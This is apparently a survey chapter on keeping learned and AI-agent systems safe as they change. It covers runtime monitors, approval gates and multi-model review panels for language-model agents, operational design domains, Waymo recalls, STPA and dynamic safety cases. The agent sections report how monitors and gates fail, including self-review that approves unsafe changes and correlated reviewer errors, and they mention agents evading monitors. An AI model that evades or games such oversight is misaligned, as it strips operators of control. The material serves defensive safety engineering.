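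Recomputing the set can take seconds or minutes, so the framework also checks between updates whether new data still fit the old range. Suppose the range at a given state is ±1.96 m/s², with a 95% chance of containing the true disturbance. New measurements at that state then give an estimate of 1.5 m/s² with a standard error of 0.5 m/s². The chance that the old range contains the true disturbance is now about 82%. If the designer requires 90%, the safe controller takes over, even though the plant is still well inside the recoverable set.

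Fisac and colleagues prove that the plant remains safe if the model's disturbance range is right at every point on one contour of $V$ between the plant's present state and the edge of the set, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Checking a whole contour requires a joint probability for many points, and their numerical methods could handle only about 25. They therefore offer a faster check of the present state alone, which limits the chance that the safety margin is about to shrink but doesn't guarantee safety for the whole run.

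Tests of the framework used small four-rotor helicopters that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. One started in midair with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. Another began with a cautious model and gradually expanded its safe set as it collected data. In a third experiment, a fan produced airflow that the vehicle had not encountered before. The vehicle retreated from the disturbed region when the check was active, but could hit the ground without it.

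The fan test is good evidence for the retreat rule because the original model was wrong in flight. But the safety calculation had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and an outside camera system measured them. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations require far more computation as the number of variables grows. The vehicle also has to detect the disturbance while it can still retreat, and a sudden strong gust might not leave enough time.

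### What a learning monitor still guarantees

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from an obstacle, when its monitor detects that the brakes can manage only 5 m/s². Stopping takes 40 m, so the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes immediately. The new recoverable set is correct, but the car is already outside it. To avoid this, the monitor has to start with enough margin for changes it hasn't detected yet, or test the brakes before the car needs them.

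A monitor that learns may also depend on the controller it checks. A gentle driving program produces little data about full braking, so a monitor that learns from that program's trips may be badly wrong about emergencies. Wan and colleagues point out that statistical bounds calibrated on one controller's runs don't automatically apply to another's. A developer who replaces the controller may therefore have to validate the monitor again, which runtime assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

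The same problem arises when a monitor uses a learned *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions about which the model is too optimistic. As with selection inflation, more searching gives the planner more errors to choose from. The model may also keep the information it needs to predict rewards but lose information about a hazard. The monitor can then fail to distinguish two situations even if their sensor data differed.

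Wang and colleagues also warn that a controller and an evaluator built on shared representations can fail together. For example, if both use the same image network and it misses a pedestrian, the controller may drive ahead and the evaluator may approve the action. Fine-tuning that network to improve driving would also change the evaluator.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes monitors that read the system's state from a symbolic world model, with thresholds that engineers set through testing. This could make the monitor easier to inspect, but a threshold set for one version of a perception network may be wrong for the next.

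The table applies Wan and colleagues' conditions to different updates. It assumes that the original argument covered any controller and that the engineer has checked for shared components.

| What changes | What the engineer can usually keep | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned controller | The whole runtime safety argument | Performance and how often the fallback takes over |
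| A perception network that the monitor also uses | The proof that the fallback works when the state estimate is accurate | The estimate's error limits and everything that relies on them |
| The world model or learned disturbance range | Evidence about sensor accuracy | The recoverable set and the permitted actions |
| The fallback controller | Evidence about the sensors and the plant | The fallback proof, the recoverable set and the permitted actions |
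| The plant, such as worn brakes | Sensor evidence, if the change doesn't affect the sensors | The plant model, the fallback proof and the recoverable set |

Taylor and Ames don't need to recheck each update because their proof covers every update their learning rule can make, but the proof applies only to a narrow class of plants. Engineers usually have to treat each update to a large neural world model as a new component.

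### Gates around language-model agents

Developers have begun to put similar monitors, often called *gates*, between language-model agents and their tools. A gate can meet the theorem's conditions for some narrow rules, such as the purchasing assistant's $100 daily limit. In that case, the state is the amount already spent that day, the permitted set contains every payment that keeps the total within the limit, and the fallback is to refuse the payment.

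A rule such as "do nothing that harms the company" is much harder to enforce. As with model releases, engineers have no agreed way to describe the system's state and no equations for how it changes, so they can't calculate a recoverable set. Refusing to act isn't always a safe fallback either, just as stopping a car isn't always safe.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that adapting Simplex and related methods to language-model agents is an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, separates the model that proposes an action from an independent evaluator, but acknowledges that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

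*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement is enough, partly because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail. This objection seems too broad, because the spending limit only needs a description of the payments to prevent. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where engineers can't list the harmful outcomes either.

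*Soteria* (2026) addresses the lack of a recoverable set by checking a plan before the agent uses any tools, since earlier actions may leave it in a state it can't recover from. A language model helps write the formal rules, which people then check against the policy. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. But if *Soteria* can't fully verify a plan within a fixed number of attempts, it continues with the best partly verified one, whereas a Simplex fallback is supposed to be the part that engineers have verified.

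He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested an approval process for agents that manage cloud computing systems. An agent submits a proposed change with supporting evidence, and a panel of two, four or seven other models votes on it, with larger panels for riskier changes. The panel combines different model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and some members can veto a change. The panel can't carry out changes itself. A separate gate does that after checking the signed votes.

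He and Yu ran 250 safe and 120 unsafe synthetic scenarios five times each. An agent reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. The mixed panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. A panel of the same size drawn from a single model family approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes, so adding more reviewers didn't help when they shared the same weaknesses. The mixed panel's median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level.

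This is a large improvement on the test set, but 120 unsafe scenarios are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Even with no failures in 120 independent scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. Also, He and Yu wrote the scenarios and labels themselves and left ambiguous cases out of the main results. The 0.3% rate is per proposal, so the risk could be higher from an agent that revises and resubmits its proposals.

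The result also depends on the panel members making different mistakes. In a statistical stress test, the share of unsafe changes approved rose from 0.1% when the members' errors were uncorrelated to 8.4% when they were fully correlated. Different model families may share training data, so engineers can't assume their errors are independent.

He and Yu claim that no change can go through without valid votes if engineers enforce the gate correctly and protect its keys. This is close to the no-bypass condition, and software can check it mechanically. But it doesn't show that the approved changes are safe, and He and Yu explicitly disclaim any mathematical guarantee that they are. They say operators must keep recalibrating the panel's error rates and correlations as models and uses change. An update to one of the reviewing models can therefore make the gate's evidence out of date, even if the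 agent that proposes the changes stays the same.

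## Operational design domains: limiting where a system may run

Besides restricting what a system may do, such as how much it can spend, engineers can restrict the conditions in which it runs, so that it rarely faces situations they haven't tested. These stated conditions are its *operational design domain* (ODD).

The idea comes from automated driving. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a version in which these conditions include the environment, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

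Another standard, ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for describing the conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of conditions in such vocabularies: stationary elements such as road types and permanent signs, changing ones such as weather, light and traffic, and moving ones such as pedestrians. An ODD usually limits the vehicle's speed too. A campus shuttle might be restricted to mapped roads with lane markings, in daylight, in no more than light rain, at up to 30 km/h.

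### From a written boundary to a safe stop

Engineers begin by specifying the operational design domain (ODD). *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that translates written ODDs into logical formulas that a program called a solver can check. The solver could detect, for example, that one rule requires lane markings while another permits only gravel tracks.

Engineers then test the system inside the domain. If ten conditions can each take four values, there are over a million combinations ($4^{10}$), too many to test them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls for tests that cover every essential scenario in the design, but people must still judge which scenarios are essential.

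The system has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. Ünal and colleagues give the example of an unmarked road, where a driving system should either refuse to start or promptly begin a safe fallback. The fallback ends in a *minimal-risk condition*, such as a car parked on the shoulder. In some systems, a human driver is supposed to take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its system Level 4. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, this means that the system drives without human intervention but only in restricted areas.

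The fallback takes time. Suppose a car isn't allowed to drive in dense fog. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), braking gently to a stop at 1.25 m/s² takes 20 seconds and 250 m. If the car detects a fog bank 100 m ahead, it makes the last 150 m of its stop in the fog, outside its domain, where the ordinary tests don't cover its driving. Engineers therefore have to test the stop in fog as well, or keep the car off the road when fog is likely.

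### What tests inside the boundary cover

Passing its tests does not show that a system is safe everywhere inside its ODD, because the evidence applies only to the version tested and the mix of conditions in the tests. An ODD usually lists the permitted conditions without specifying how common each one is, and it can stay the same while the component changes.

Suppose the shuttle's ODD permits both pedestrians and electric scooters. Version A of its software fails to detect 10 in a million pedestrians and 20 in a million scooters. Version B misses 5 in a million pedestrians but 500 in a million scooters. During testing, scooters make up 1% of the pedestrians and scooters the shuttle encounters. A year later, they make up 20%. The table shows the misses per million encounters.

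| | 1% scooters | 20% scooters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version A | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Version B | 9.95 | 104 |

The evidence applies to version A in the original traffic. If only the traffic changes, the miss rate rises slightly. If only the software changes, a test in the original traffic shows a small improvement, so the developer would probably approve the update. Together, the two changes make the shuttle about ten times as dangerous, even though it never leaves its domain.

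Separate results for each kind of road user would have given a warning. A million test encounters include about 10,000 scooters. Version B would miss about five of them, and version A would probably miss none.

### The school-bus recall

A 2025 Waymo update changed the AI component but not the limits on where it could run. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the update. Some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

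Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had not caused this behavior until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the new predictions led the software to classify the car as blocking the bus, and the existing feature then moved the car out of the way.

The release was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 systems. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

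School buses are ordinary traffic, and the filing mentions no change in where or when the cars could drive, so rechecking the ODD would have found nothing wrong. Testing the new prediction method alone might also have missed the problem, since the behavior came from the method's interaction with the older feature.

The fix was another new version, and the evidence for it is also doubtful. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

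### A narrower domain for the learned component

European aviation guidance distinguishes the *operational domain*, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the ODD, which describes the conditions for the machine-learning component inside it. Road engineers often use one name for both. The distinction matters because a neural network that reads camera images receives pixel values, not a condition such as "good visibility".

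Suppose an aircraft is permitted to use a camera and a neural network to find a 45-metre-wide runway from 5 km away. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, the runway is about 26 pixels wide at that distance. Suppose also that the network was trained only on runways at least 40 pixels wide, a width the runway doesn't reach until the aircraft is about 3.2 km away. Between 5 and 3.2 km, the aircraft is within its operating limits, but the network is receiving images outside its domain. With a wider-angle lens, the aircraft would have to get even closer before the images were inside that domain, though its operating limits would be the same.

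*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines the component's domain using such parameters and the categories of data it may encounter, whereas road engineers usually start from driving scenarios. This makes the boundary more precise, but an engineer who changes the sensor or retrains the network on different images has to check the domain again.

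### Writing a boundary that a sensor can check

"Light rain" is clear enough in a document, but a car needs a numerical limit and an instrument to measure the rain. A rain gauge at the airport may be 20 km away, and a windshield sensor measures water on the glass, which could be spray from a truck. No instrument measures some other conditions, such as "confusing roadworks".

Ünal and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could act as ODD sensors without extra training. They collected 2,320 images of 232 road conditions, from lane markings to hail, and prompted models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the condition. The best prompts defined each condition, split the work among specialist roles and required reasoning before an answer. This approach is attractive because an engineer can add a condition to the ODD by writing a definition.

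But this isn't strong evidence that the models could monitor a boundary. The researchers chose unambiguous images of each condition, mostly in daylight, and this part of the study counted correct detections but not false alarms. They also used only ten images per condition, so a model that recognized all ten could still plausibly miss 26% of cases in use ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

The list of conditions may be incomplete. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that written domains depend on people's understanding of what varies, and that engineers use the same description to guide data collection, testing and deployment. A factor nobody thought of can therefore be missing from the training data, the tests and the monitor.

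*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes calculating the boundary from recorded data instead of having experts write it. This boundary can be checked because it consists of measured quantities. But the system may not perform well in a region with plenty of data, and the boundary will still omit any factor that no sensor records.

### Noticing the exit

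*Out-of-distribution detection* compares a new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. The engineer sets the alarm threshold to balance missed exits from the operational design domain against false alarms, which is difficult because exits are usually rare.

Suppose a car is outside its domain for one minute in every thousand, and its detector raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 5% of the others. In 100,000 minutes there are 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If the car pulled over at every alarm, it would stop about every 20 minutes, and fewer than 2% of the stops would be necessary. With a stricter threshold the car would be usable, but the detector would miss more of the times when the car is outside its domain.

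*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that detectors of unfamiliar input don't establish whether conditions are still within the ODD. A car with unusual paint may be unfamiliar but harmless. A school bus is familiar, so such a detector would probably have raised no alarm throughout the events of autumn 2025. If the detector works from the network's internal activity, retraining the network also changes which inputs it flags as unfamiliar.

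Two other Waymo recalls show what can go wrong after deployment. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding.

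In the other case, the cars didn't reliably recognize the condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into closed or active freeway construction zones. In six, in Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognizing them. In seven, around San Francisco, they drove between cones because they failed to recognize the zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events and resumed it in late June with new software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving again in November, after California barred its cars from freeways over further incidents in construction zones.

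The thirteen entries aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because the filing doesn't include how many construction zones the cars handled correctly. But they suggest that narrowing a domain is a good emergency measure, since Waymo could do it within hours without retraining anything. The restriction works only if something other than the perception system making the errors, such as a map, a forecast or a list of planned closures, shows where the danger is.

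### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

An engineer who has proved a system safe can monitor the proof's assumptions directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explain how, using an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A tool called Verisig verified a model of the vehicle and its neural controller. They list six of the assumptions:

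- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
- A3: the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate within a set error.
- A4: so are the measured distance and heading to the pipeline.
- A5: the detector doesn't miss obstacles.
- A6: it doesn't report obstacles that aren't there.

Requiring all six at every moment would be too cautious. If the detector reports no obstacle, a false report can't be the problem and the obstacle distance isn't in use, so only A1, A2, A4 and A5 matter. If it does report one, A5 drops out and the other five matter. (The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

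Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. When no obstacle is reported, only four of the six assumptions matter. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying gives a combined probability of 81%, but that is right only if the errors are independent. They may not be, since murky water can spoil several measurements at once. Without knowing how the errors are related, the engineer can say only that the combined probability is between 80% and 95%. If all six assumptions had to hold, the lower bound would be 70%, so leaving out the two irrelevant ones makes the combined monitor noticeably less prone to false alarms.

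The result is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, since the vehicle may well stay safe even when an assumption fails. The bound holds only if the monitors are well calibrated and the list of assumptions is complete. Ruchkin and colleagues were still building their case studies and gave no error rates, so the paper supports the method's logic more than its performance.

The six assumptions cover changes in the water and the vehicle better than changes in the software. None of them requires the controller to be the version that Verisig analyzed. An engineer could add that as a seventh and check it by comparing the weights file with the original. Retraining the perception network is harder to handle because the monitors for A3 to A6 need recalibrating for the new network's errors.

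### Can a general-purpose model have a domain?

A language model that answers questions about anything has no obvious boundary on its use. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes its risks intractable to evaluate. Risk depends on how likely a hazard is and how severe its effects would be, and both depend on the use. A wrong number that is harmless in a poem could kill someone in a prescription. She says most audits measure general properties of a model without stating where it will operate.

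She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design under particular requirements and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes an ODD for each application, covering the field of use, the people involved, the interfaces, the protected groups who might be harmed and the assets at risk. She therefore thinks general-purpose models can be assessed, but only one use at a time. Trail of Bits (2023), the security company that published her paper, likewise argued to the US government that AI accountability needs a defined context.

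Limiting a model to a defined domain works well for a company that builds the model into one product. It fits a public chatbot less well, because a user can move from recipes to drug doses in a single conversation, and the developer would need a reliable way to detect when the conversation leaves the domain. If one model serves 50 applications, they also share one set of weights, so an update meant for one means checking all 50 assessments again.

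Designers can also define a domain by the tools and permissions an agent has. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but can't browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Unlike a weather condition such as rain, a list of permitted tools is exact, and ordinary software can enforce it. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) similarly defines an agent's limits by the knowledge it uses, the tools it acts through and the checks its actions must pass.

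A list of tools limits what a system can do but, unlike a road ODD, doesn't limit the situations the system meets. The airline agent can still receive any message a customer types. The list makes the hazards much easier to count, which addresses a large part of Khlaaf's objection, but it doesn't show that the agent will refund the right people. It protects even less against harmful answers, since a chatbot can give bad medical advice without any tools.

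### Domains written for agents

An operational design domain usually covers physical surroundings, sensing and context. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adds who has authorized the action and which social rules apply. In its example, a language model directs a care-home robot. If Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, the software blocks the robot from visiting it. The robot may use a poorly lit corridor that is still within the domain, but at a lower speed.

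Within the domain, the paper also sets an *autonomy envelope*, which limits how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The time limit could be especially useful for language models, because software can count steps exactly. The model in Mittal's link-following experiment did well up to eight steps and badly at sixteen, so an engineer might set its limit at eight or fewer. The paper leaves open how to maintain the guarantees when conditions drift from those under which engineers certified the domain.

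*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) defines an operational design domain for agents that defend computer networks. The domain has four dimensions: the assets an agent may touch, the times it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved, and the responses it may use. In the paper's worked example, the agent may isolate a test machine on its own but needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service. If it lacks up-to-date information about planned maintenance, it may only give advice. Operators must have at least two independent ways to halt it.

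Kang and colleagues also describe an imagined failure in which a company carries out an approved migration that nobody has entered in the agent's domain. The agent sees thousands of files being renamed on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and cuts the server off, which interrupts a customer service. The boundary here depends on a calendar, which can be wrong, just as a rain sensor can. The paper presents such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the framework would prevent harm.

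The feature that lets the domain widen temporarily in an emergency seems risky. For example, strong signs of ransomware might let the agent isolate production systems that are normally off limits. If the agent's own model also rates how serious the signs are, a single mistake could both prompt the action and authorize it. A separate detector would be a better source for that rating.

The framework records which version of the model, prompt and procedure produced each command, but the version isn't one of the domain's four dimensions. It also requires an independent evaluation and quick installation of safety updates, and an update can make the evaluation out of date. If the domain included the tested versions, an unreviewed update would take the agent outside it, and the agent could go back to only giving advice until someone had evaluated the new version.

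## Hazard analysis and safety cases for systems that change

Before a new version of a learned component is deployed, someone has to decide how much of the old safety argument still applies. This is difficult because a hazard analysis usually describes the system as it was when the analysts finished.

### How a finished analysis goes out of date

In STPA, an accident can happen when a controller's process model stops matching the process, and the controller may be a person. Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to flag dangerous prescriptions. Its pharmacists know that the model reliably catches overdoses in children, so they check children's prescriptions less carefully. If an update makes the learned model worse at this, the pharmacists' process model becomes wrong, and their lighter checks are no longer safe, even though they are working the same way as before. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization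 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists model updates and online learning among the things a human controller may fail to understand about an AI system.

Leveson describes a related problem, *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket reused, unchanged, guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and one number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch. In Waymo's school-bus recall, the software's prediction method had changed, but the feature for getting out of a bus's way had not.

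Change can also be gradual. In the 1990s the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organizations drift toward the boundary of safe operation as managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones. Managers can tell when the organization is close to bankruptcy, and staff can tell when they are close to exhaustion, but they often can't see the safety boundary until they cross it. Each shortcut seems justified because nothing bad followed the last one.

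A period without accidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a system has a 5% chance of an accident each year, it has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Barrett and colleagues warn that regulators and companies may mistake luck for safety and relax their rules after such a period. They also report Leveson's view that fixing what triggered an accident is not enough, because the organization may have let several other controls decay. She recommends regular audits and a procedure for managing changes, which can find these weaknesses before they contribute to an accident.

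### A second control loop

A standard STPA diagram may have no place for whatever changes the controller. Diemert and Weber (2023) add one in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* by dividing the system into a *managed system*, which does the work, and a *managing system*, which adapts it. In their simplest example, the managed system is a water heater with an ordinary feedback controller. The managing system monitors conditions such as the flow of incoming water and adjusts the controller's gains.

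The managing system forms a second loop around the first. *Probes* collect information from the heater, four components monitor, analyze, plan and execute the adaptation, and *effectors* apply the new settings. The four components share a store of knowledge about the heater and its surroundings. This store is their process model, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other process model. Diemert and Weber treat each component as a controller that can take unsafe actions. They note that most earlier methods assumed the managing system would adapt correctly.

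What the analyst has to consider depends on the type of adaptation:

| Type | What the managing system may do | Conditions to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Change only things that don't affect safety functions | A probe or effector that interferes with the managed system, for example by using up its processor time |
| I | Choose from settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | A setting from outside the approved list, a corrupted list, or a setting applied incorrectly |
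| II | Choose from settings that are each safe only in stated conditions | A setting applied when its conditions don't hold, perhaps because information was late, missing or wrong |
| III | Use settings that nobody could list or show to be safe in advance | Everything under Type II, plus a fail-safe that acts late or not at all, and goals that are out of date or in conflict |

Diemert and Weber intended their classification for systems that adapt themselves, but it also suits retraining. A newly trained model is normally Type III, because the designers could not examine it when they designed the system. Returning to an older approved version is probably Type II, because that version is safe only if it can handle the data and habits its successor leaves behind. Retraining that keeps the weights within a certified box is also close to Type II, because the certificate depends on the data staying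 similar.

The method was tried on three systems. It identified 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios for a water heater, 29 and 33 for a network of wireless sensors that reports to security staff, and 45 and 60 for an unmanned underwater vehicle. In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down, and the managing system correctly detects this. But the system's stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it selects too high a speed and the vehicle records bad measurements.

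These results show that analysts can apply the method to quite different systems. Diemert and Weber didn't compare it with ordinary STPA, so the results don't show that it finds hazards STPA would miss. They also did all three analyses themselves, and acknowledge that other analysts might get very different results.

### One row for a retrained model

When a hospital's software team retrains its prescription model, the team is a controller one level above the model, and the model is part of the process the team controls. "Deploy update" is one of the team's control actions. If software retrains and installs the model automatically every night, that software issues the action, and the team controls the software by setting the tests a new version must pass.

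Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, drew a loop of this kind for a language system at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization for space programs. The system searches internal weekly reports for risks that affect several customers. In its tuning loop, the developer is the controller, the tuning criteria are the control action and the training results are the feedback. The developer's process model is the false-alarm rate the system has achieved. If the style of the reports later changes, the training results won't show the change, so Crombie and Byrne also call for monitoring the system's inputs and results.

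STPA asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the prescription model, the row might look like this:

| Deploying the update is unsafe if it is... | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The new version is better on average but misses more overdoses in children | The team must not deploy a version that does worse on any listed hazard |
| Too early | The new version raises twice as many flags, and the pharmacy hasn't added staff | The team must wait until the people who rely on the model are ready for its new behavior |
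| Too late | The team knows the model misses a dangerous drug combination, but the fix takes three weeks to approve | Within a day of confirming a fault, the team must fix it or add a temporary safeguard |
| Withheld | A new drug goes on sale and nobody updates the model | Pharmacists must check prescriptions for a new drug by hand until the model covers it |

The "too early" case can make the system worse even when the model gets better. Suppose version 3 catches 90% of dangerous prescriptions and raises 50 flags per shift. Version 4 catches 95% but raises 100 flags. The pharmacist needs six minutes for each flag, so she can review only 80 in an eight-hour shift. If she reviews flags in random order and the remaining prescriptions go through unchecked, the hospital stops only 76% of dangerous prescriptions ($0.95 \times 0.8$), down from 90%.

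An accurate output can itself also be dangerous. Smith and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that learns to avoid collisions by banking left. This may earn the highest reward in training, but when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. A retrained version that followed its reward more accurately could be more dangerous around human pilots.

Analysts also have to consider whether a correct action takes effect. If some of the hospital's computers keep running version 3, the team may believe it has fixed a fault that is still there. A rollout that stops halfway would leave pharmacists on different wards working with different versions.

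The constraints can conflict, because waiting until the pharmacy is ready can delay an urgent fix, while deploying sooner can overload the pharmacist. A temporary safeguard, such as having a second person check the affected drugs, makes it possible to satisfy both. The row shows what the team has to find out and who else has to be ready before deploying version 4, but not whether version 4 is safe.

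### STPA applied to frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues treat deploying a fine-tuned model or a new standing instruction as a way for staff to correct a misbehaving AI system. They also list updates as a cause of wrong process models, so an update that fixes one problem can leave staff with false beliefs about the system. Their analysis covers one simple control loop during operation. It leaves out systems that modify their own training and mostly leaves out the management layers above the operators, where companies make many decisions about updates.

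Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyze a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own code. One of the eight hazards they identify is safeguards that don't match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. From this they derive the constraint that the safeguards must always be adequate for the model. If they aren't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. This second requirement is more useful after an update, because the company can act on it while it still lacks evidence about the new version.

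The STPA part of the study covers seven control actions, including stopping the agent and changing its permissions, but not deploying a model. Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA to look for missing roles in AI companies' published safety frameworks and related rules. They found a named executive who could authorize temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody named to pause or restrict it. Someone inside the companies may well have that job. If not, a bad update could stay in use because nobody is responsible for withdrawing it.

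Their clearest findings about updates come from a third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which analysts use to find ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a hazard. When a company replaces its model, the agent's behavior changes all at once while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model, which is a sudden form of asynchronous evolution.

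The other pattern resembles Rasmussen's drift. The same company policies set the agent's permissions, the code-review rules and the alert thresholds, so pressure to work faster can weaken all of them together. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful code changes, so one harmful change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate rises to 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through. That is a sixteenfold increase, but someone reviewing a single safeguard would see only a doubling.

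Carlucci and colleagues also describe a loop that doesn't require retraining. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which reviewers and later agents use to judge what is normal. A systematic mistake can therefore become part of the tests that should catch it.

The study is based on public documents and doesn't confirm that any of these patterns occur in a real company. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The study gives companies a good list of things to check, and they have the records to do so.

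### Safety cases that keep track of changes

A safety case can go out of date, like a hazard analysis. In a *dynamic safety case*, engineers link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. Monitors check these assumptions while the system runs. When an assumption fails or a component changes, software marks the claims that depend on it as lapsed until someone renews them.

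For the prescription model, the case might contain three claims:

- The model flags at least 90% of dangerous prescriptions. The evidence is a test of version 3, and the claim assumes that version 3 is running.
- The pharmacist reviews every flag. The evidence is a month of logs, and the claim assumes no more than 80 flags per shift.
- The dispensing computer refuses 20 specific drug combinations, whatever the model does. The evidence is a test of that computer, and the claim assumes that its software hasn't changed.

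When the team installs version 4, the claim about the model's accuracy lapses immediately, while the claim about the dispensing computer still holds. Partway through the first shift, the monitor also marks the claim about the pharmacist as lapsed, because version 4 has raised 100 flags. This claim had seemed unaffected because nobody had changed her work. If the engineers had linked the number of flags to the model's version, they would have known to check this claim before the update.

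Some assumptions take much longer to check. Suppose the model's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the hospital has one dangerous prescription a day. After ten weeks, a monitor designed to give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time would have only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the change. Marking a claim as lapsed protects patients only if it leads to action, such as going back to version 3 or checking every prescription by hand.

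For simpler systems, engineers already have methods that update the assurance case as the system changes. Diemert and Weber describe one called ENTRUST, which checks each new configuration against mathematical models while the system runs and adds the results to the system's assurance case. This works because engineers can model how the system behaves in each configuration, but they have no such model of how a retrained language model behaves.

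In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but it left when and how to update them after deployment to future research. Later that year, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system, based on methods from self-driving cars, that would partly automate the updates. They demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about offensive hacking abilities.

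A later research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, proposes *continuous assurance cases*, in which evidence from deployment can strengthen, weaken or invalidate a claim. It recommends keeping proofs, test statistics and field observations separate instead of combining them into one confidence score. This matters after an update, because a proof about the dispensing computer may still hold when the test statistics for the model do not. The agenda also notes that a lapsed assumption doesn't necessarily mean the system is unsafe. A change in the data might only require engineers to recalibrate a monitor's threshold.

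### Which claims survive an update?

The agenda aims to reduce the work mainly through *local re-assurance*. Engineers would write a contract for each component, stating the conditions it needs and what its outputs must satisfy. If an updated component still meets its contract, they would recheck only that component and keep the claims about the rest of the system.

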